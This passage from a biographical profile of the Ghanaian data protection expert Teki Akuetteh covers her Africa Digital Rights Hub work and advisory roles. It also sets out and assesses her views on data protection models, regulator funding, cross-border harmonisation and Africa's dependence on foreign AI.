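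Côte d'Ivoire stood out because it charged 5,000 CFA francs for its new biometric card and required applicants to pay online. Close to half the population lived on less than 750 francs a day, so the card would cost them at least six days' income. The Hub recommended free cards and an offline way to apply. It also pointed out that a card doesn't help if the service behind it fails, as when a hospital makes insured patients pay anyway.

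Smith Oduro-Marfo, then a doctoral student in political science in Canada, worked with Akuetteh on all three identity studies. The studies agree, but they are largely the work of the same people, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

The Hub also covers children's data. In September 2023 it launched a report on data privacy and trust, and GhanaWeb (2023) reported that Date-Bah called for institutions that collect personal data to work together to protect children's rights.

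In 2026 the Hub and the GSMA ran a workshop for data protection authorities in Abidjan, alongside the annual conference of the Network of African Data Protection Authorities (NADPA). It covered mobile money scams and "outcome-based" regulation, according to GSMA's *NADPA 2026* (2026). A speaker at the Hub's 2024 summit had explained that under this approach, regulators and companies agree on the result they want, write a code together and collect evidence that the companies can be trusted. For example, they might agree to reduce scams and then decide which details of a suspicious account an operator may pass to a bank.

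The approach suits a regulator with few staff, but it relies on companies acting in good faith and falls short of the "year of enforcement" that Kavaarpuo had declared in Ghana. The GSMA reported afterwards that participants had shared case studies and discussed closer coordination between regulators, but it did not mention any agreement.

### Advisory roles

Akuetteh has also advised several international bodies. Most of the evidence comes from short biographies on the Africa Digital Rights' Hub site and in Principles for Data Economy's *Teki Akuetteh Falconer (Executive Director of the Africa Digital Rights' Hub)* from 2021, A+ Alliance's *Teki Akuetteh* and NADPA's *Teki Akuetteh*. People in her position usually supply such biographies themselves. The exception is the African Journal on Privacy and Data Protection, which lists her on its own advisory board.

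| Body | What it does | Her role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Pulse | Develops uses of data and AI for the UN's aid and development work | Member of its privacy advisory group | Biographies only, including one from 2021 |
| UN special rapporteur on privacy | Independent expert who reports to the UN on the right to privacy | Member of a taskforce on health data | A+ Alliance biography only |
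| Center for Global Development | Washington think tank on development policy | Non-resident fellow | Biographies, one from 2021; the Center also has a profile of her |
| Global Partnership on AI | Brings governments and experts together on responsible AI | Sat on its data governance committee | NADPA biography only |
| Global Privacy Assembly | World forum of data protection authorities | Sat on an advisory body; details not given | NADPA biography only |
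| Think20 | Network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies | Sat on its digital transformation taskforce | NADPA biography only |
| African Journal on Privacy and Data Protection | Academic journal | Member of its advisory board | The journal's own list |

Her roles at the last three international bodies in the table, the Global Partnership on AI, the Global Privacy Assembly and Think20, are best treated as past, because the NADPA biography says she "has also sat on" them, without giving dates. The biographies describe the two UN roles and the fellowship in the present tense, but they are old or undated, so she may have left any of these posts. A report from late 2026 confirms only one of her roles outside Ghana's government, her leadership of the Hub.

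The list may also count one appointment twice. According to the Hub's biography, she was on the advisory committee for the 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, held in 2018. The conference later became the Global Privacy Assembly, so the two entries could refer to the same work. The Assembly's members are public authorities, and Akuetteh no longer worked for one in 2018, so she must have served on the committee as an outside expert.

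## What does she argue about data protection and AI in Africa?

Akuetteh mainly argues that African countries need money, skilled staff and cooperation between regulators more than they need better-worded data protection laws. She made this argument at an expert roundtable in 2021, and later in her interview with Oxford researchers and at the Hub's summits. The interview is undated but probably comes from 2023 or soon after, because one question mentions the European Union's Digital Services Act, which became law in late 2022.

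### Which model to follow

On 20 May 2021 the Center for Global Development asked 30 experts whether existing data protection laws suit poor countries. *Are Current Models of Data Protection Fit for Purpose?* (Pisa and Nwankwo, 2021) summarises the discussion, which Akuetteh helped open.

She described three models of data protection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is a comprehensive privacy law based on individual rights. The United States mostly has separate privacy laws for particular sectors, and its states increasingly write their own. China combines the two approaches but gives its government broad exemptions to obtain and use personal data.

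She advised governments to start with the "mischief" they want to cure, a legal term for the harm behind a law, and then borrow from whichever model deals with it. Kavaarpuo described one such harm in a speech that the Ghana News Agency reported in March 2026. After a young teacher defaulted on a mobile loan she had taken out in a family emergency, the lender used her phone contacts to humiliate her. A government that wanted to stop this would need tight limits on what an app may take from a phone and a quick way for people to complain. A government that wanted data-processing work from Europe would care more about having rules that European regulators recognise.

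Akuetteh thought a country's choice of data protection model mattered less than its means to enforce it. Most African countries, she said, could not afford to run a system like the GDPR. American-style laws would bring other problems, since parliaments would have to pass several of them and people would have no protection in sectors those laws didn't cover.

Other participants thought the sector-by-sector approach would be even harder. Each law can take years to draft and pass, and some sectors have much weaker regulators than others, so a country could protect bank customers well but leave patients unprotected. The participants agreed unanimously that governments should start from the GDPR and adapt it, though poor countries would still have to find a way to run this expensive model cheaply.

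WhatsApp's 2021 change to its terms of use was the roundtable's best evidence for Akuetteh's view. The company said at first that it would not force European users to share personal information with its parent, Facebook. It made no such promise in Africa, although many African countries had similar laws. Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa, which promotes a single African digital market, blamed weak enforcement, but also said that most African countries have little power over such companies on their own. A bigger budget for one regulator might therefore not have changed WhatsApp's decision.

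The wording of a law also matters more than Akuetteh suggests. Act 843's fines, for example, would be too low to worry a bank however much money the Commission had. Money doesn't protect a regulator from politicians either, as her own removal in 2017 showed. Only Parliament can fix these weaknesses, by amending the Act.

### Whether to register companies first

Participants in the roundtable disagreed about how a new regulator should spend its first years. Many laws, including Ghana's, require organisations that use personal data to register. Several participants said that handling registrations could easily overwhelm a small office and take staff away from investigations, and one added that a registered company may not treat data any better. Others wanted early registration so that the regulator would know who holds what data. They suggested limiting the duty to "significant" users of data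 and making the online forms easy.

Pisa and Nwankwo do not say which side Akuetteh took. Ghana's experience supports the critics' point about workload, since the Commission had registered few organisations before 2026 even though nearly everyone had to register. A narrower requirement would have let it start with banks, telecoms companies and hospitals.

Suyash Rai of Carnegie India, a think tank, proposed another way to deal with the shortage of money. He wanted India to set up its regulator before passing the law, so that the regulator could build some capacity first, and then to bring the law into force in stages, starting where the risks were highest. He hoped this would avoid delays like South Africa's, where the law took effect seven years after it passed. His plan is consistent with Akuetteh's point about resources, but under it a regulator would respond to scarcity by choosing its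 targets carefully, which it can do without waiting for a bigger budget.

### Who should pay the regulator

In the Global Economic Governance Programme interview, the interviewer said that African data protection authorities have about a tenth of the average budget of Western ones. Akuetteh replied that governments and international donors could fund them but advised against direct funding from companies, because a regulator has to be independent. She also wanted governments to work out what a regulator would cost before creating one. The World Bank's money for Ghana's Commission had not been enough.

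She would instead use public contracts to get companies to comply. When a government hires a firm such as Amazon or Huawei, she said, the call for proposals should include data protection and cybersecurity requirements, and officials should judge the bids on them. A health ministry buying storage for patients' records, for example, could require each bidder to assess how its system might harm patients and to say who could open the files. The ministry would then mark down a bid with vague answers, even a cheap one, before handing over any records.

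This gives governments leverage when a supplier most wants to please them. It doesn't affect companies that sell nothing to the state, such as most loan apps, and it needs officials who can tell a good assessment from a bad one. Akuetteh herself says that governments struggle to hire such people. The ministry may also want weak safeguards because it plans to use the data freely.

Her funding rule leaves the regulator dependent on politicians, who can cut its budget. Compulsory fees from companies could avoid this, because a company that dislikes an investigation cannot legally withhold them as it could a donation. The Hub, which is not a regulator, accepts sponsorship from companies including Meta and Google.

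Kavaarpuo has since made a similar argument about contracts. At a conference in Accra in September 2026, he said governments could use public purchasing to demand systems they can audit and data they can move to another supplier, according to AIthropology Lab's *Radar — Accra and the struggle to build African AI* (2026).

### Harmonisation without uniformity

Akuetteh uses "harmonisation" to mean making different countries' laws work together without making them identical. She told the Oxford interviewer that the GDPR would have had much less effect if only one or two European countries had adopted it, so African countries need to act together too. But she thought requiring the same law everywhere would cause trouble across 54 countries with very different circumstances.

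She saw more similarities than differences in the existing laws. Most recognise a right to privacy, require a lawful reason for using data and give people some rights over it. They differ mainly in how independent the regulators are and how well they enforce the law. She therefore proposed starting with agreements between pairs of regulators, which the African Union Commission could encourage, and building these into a network. Her model was a memorandum between the regulators of Mauritius and South Africa on moving data between the two countries. She gave no details of its terms, so it is unclear how much it changed for companies.

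Suppose Ghana and Mauritius signed such an agreement, and a payments company in Accra wanted a Mauritian firm to handle its customer support. The two regulators would first compare their laws and record which protections each accepted as equivalent. The company would name Mauritius in its registration with the Commission, tell its customers who would receive their data, and sign a contract with the Mauritian firm on security. It could rely on the regulators' comparison instead of paying lawyers for its own. If the Mauritian firm leaked the data, a customer could complain in Accra, and the Commission would ask its counterpart in Mauritius to investigate.

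The saving would be larger in a country with strict rules on exporting data. According to the Africa Digital Rights Hub's report on its 2023 summit, a company in Uganda must check that the receiving country protects data as well as Uganda does, and must swear an oath not to send data anywhere that doesn't. Ghana's planned new law would add rules on transfers abroad, so an agreement would probably matter more to Ghanaian companies once Parliament passes the law.

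Agreements between pairs of countries don't scale well, though. Roughly 30 African countries had data protection laws at the time of the 2021 roundtable, and about 36 did by early 2024, according to Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* (2024). Linking 36 countries in pairs would take 630 agreements. Regulators would presumably start with their main trading partners, so companies in small countries could wait a long time.

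At the Lagos summit in November 2026, Akuetteh said that differences between Nigerian and Ghanaian law could affect transfers of information and money. She added that identical laws would not be enough, because different regulators apply them and "One person's interpretation may differ", as allAfrica quoted her. This is a good argument against spending years on a uniform text, but it is also a problem for her own proposal. A new regulator may read an agreement differently from the one who signed it, and Ghana's Commission has changed its head after both recent changes of ruling party. In Lagos, she argued that partnerships would build trust between regulators and help them agree on a simple way to move data.

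### The case for a continental regulator

A bolder plan would have one authority enforce data protection across Africa. Sena Dei-Tutu, who moderated a panel at the 2023 summit, suggested a body like the European Union, to which countries would give up some sovereignty. Supporters at the summit said that companies could then follow one set of rules in every country, and that Africa could bargain with international technology companies as a bloc. Bargaining as a bloc would address Quaye's complaint about WhatsApp, but a memorandum between two regulators would not.

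Panellists pointed out that the African Union cannot punish a member country for ignoring data protection law unless members amend the union's founding treaty. Because of colonial rule, many governments don't want an outside body controlling their laws. The African Union's data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention of 2014, has had little effect because countries were slow to ratify it. Some panellists preferred to start with regional blocs such as ECOWAS.

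Akuetteh's route is the more realistic one for now, and African regulators are working on making it less laborious. Kavaarpuo said in September 2026 that he chairs a working group on data transfers in NADPA, their network. The group is considering tools including standard contract clauses and certificates. If several countries accepted the same clauses, a Ghanaian company could use one contract in all of them, without hundreds of separate agreements or a continental authority. Regulators were still discussing harmonisation and transfers at their annual meeting in May 2026, according to the Kenyan Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *NADPA AGM Conference in Côte d'Ivoire* (2026).

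### Trade, small firms and access

In December 2023 Akuetteh applied these ideas to the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). She told the Hub's summit that countries were held back by unequal access to digital technology, policies that governments had not fully carried out, and weak enforcement of data protection law.

She asked for harmonised laws, a mechanism for transferring data between countries, and certification that would let companies show foreign partners they handle data properly. She was particularly concerned about small firms, which often struggle to comply, and wanted to help them with simpler laws, clear duties, guidelines for each sector and practical tools. She also suggested that individual countries explore digital free zones for businesses that meet data protection standards.

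Some of these aims conflict. Certification costs money, so it could shut out the small firms she wants to help unless somebody subsidises it. Size is also a poor guide to risk, since a loan app with five employees can hold the contact lists of thousands of people. Panellists at the same session suggested that small firms in high-risk sectors should be trained in data protection before they get a licence, which would deal with part of the problem. A free zone could leave a country with one standard for exporters and a lower one for everybody else.

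Governments have since adopted the protocol. In December 2025, Ghana's communications minister warned that countries would gain little from it unless they developed their own technology (Dankwah, 2025, *Africa cannot build a thriving digital market being consumers of foreign technologies*).

Akuetteh connects data protection with access to technology. Closing the 2023 summit, she called data protection a cornerstone of Africa's economic and social development and said that nobody should be left behind in the digital world. Panellists at the 2024 summit had different priorities, arguing that talk of data protection means little to communities without basics such as electricity, according to the Africa Digital Rights Hub's report. But the first loan app on a new phone can harm its user, so there is a good case for extending access and protection together.

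### Civil society and identity systems

Akuetteh told the Oxford interviewer that civil society can hold governments to account, and gave the example of Huduma Namba, a Kenyan plan to give every citizen a single identification number. Campaigners challenged the plan in court, and she credits their lawsuits with leading to Kenya's data protection law.

The Hub's account of the 2023 summit broadly supports her. Kenyans feared surveillance and misuse of their fingerprints and other details, a court temporarily halted the scheme, and Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019. There was also a wider public outcry, so the lawsuits were probably one of several pressures. India is arguably a clearer case. Rai told the 2021 roundtable that, after a dispute over the country's biometric identity system, India's Supreme Court had recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017 and had directed the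 government to create a data protection framework.

This can also be slow, as in India, which still had only a bill nearly four years after the ruling. Lawsuits are expensive too, as Akuetteh acknowledges, and winning one does not guarantee that the government will behave better. Many Kenyans still distrusted the state with their data after the 2019 Act, and a later identity scheme, Maisha Namba, met similar opposition.

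In a separate speech at the 2023 summit, Akuetteh divided an identity scheme into enrolment, issuing the card and managing the record afterwards, and said that data protection rules apply at every stage. She said officials should collect as little data as they need, explain what it is for, keep it accurate and let people correct it. She argued that this would reduce discrimination and exclusion as well as misuse of data.

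It would help less with exclusion than with misuse. The right to correct a record does not help someone whom an officer refuses to register. People with "foreign" surnames faced that danger in the Hub's study of Ghanaian border towns. They would need a quick appeal against the officer's decision, which is a matter for identity and citizenship law.

### AI that Africa does not own

Akuetteh's clearest published statement on AI, in the Oxford interview, expresses her worry about Africa's dependence on foreign technology. She recalled someone wondering whether it was too late for Africa to claim any digital resource as its own. She said the idea was painful but matched reality, because Africans mostly use platforms and services from elsewhere and most of the infrastructure is outside Africa. She concluded that the continent needed something that didn't rely solely on "AI technology that we don't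 even own", and that it should look beyond digital technology for a niche of its own.

She did not say what the niche might be, which makes the proposal hard to assess. A country can also benefit from a technology without owning it. Developers can adapt models that foreign companies release for others to use, such as Meta's Llama, which panellists discussed at the 2023 summit. They would still depend on a foreign company for the next version, so her worry still applies, but the question becomes how much dependence is acceptable.

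Governments can also control AI that they don't own. Morocco suspended the use of facial recognition in 2019, and in 2023 Senegal's regulator refused to let a company use it to monitor employees, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both countries applied existing data protection law.

The interviewer also asked how much freedom African states have to shape their own rules when the EU is passing laws such as its AI Act. Akuetteh answered that it depends on whether they know what they want and turn up to negotiate with a strong position. She said Europe's rules may not work unchanged elsewhere, and that African countries were finding they had to adapt the GDPR to their own infrastructure and circumstances. She didn't discuss the contents of the AI Act, so her doubt about European AI rules extends her view of the GDPR.

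There is a reasonable case for copying European rules, because international companies already know them and a small country that borrows them saves years of drafting. Some African governments seem to agree. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) describes a data protection framework with provisions close to parts of the EU's AI Act. It also cites an audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, which found consistent bias against small businesses led by women. Ghana's present law would give such a business little help, because its right to challenge automated decisions does not cover loan applications. Akuetteh's "mischief" test works well here, because a government that started from the biased loan decision would see the gap at once.

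Ghana's policy has moved quickly since the interview. CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025) reports that the government shelved an AI strategy for 2023–2033 after the change of power. The government launched a new strategy for 2025–2035 in April 2026. At the launch, President Mahama called for AI that reflects Ghanaian values and realities, according to Wolfenden's *Ghana Launches First National AI Strategy to Drive Inclusive Growth* (2026). That month the Commission endorsed an international statement on privacy and AI-generated images, according to Rainbow Radio's *DPC Ghana joins global enforcement effort on privacy risks in AI-generated content* (2026). Besides the new data protection law, the government is preparing an Emerging Technologies Bill to oversee AI systems, according to the Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications.

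Akuetteh chairs the Commission's board, but she does not appear to have published a statement of her own on any of these AI measures. Her reported remarks in Lagos in November 2026 were about harmonisation and did not mention AI. She does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks from AI.
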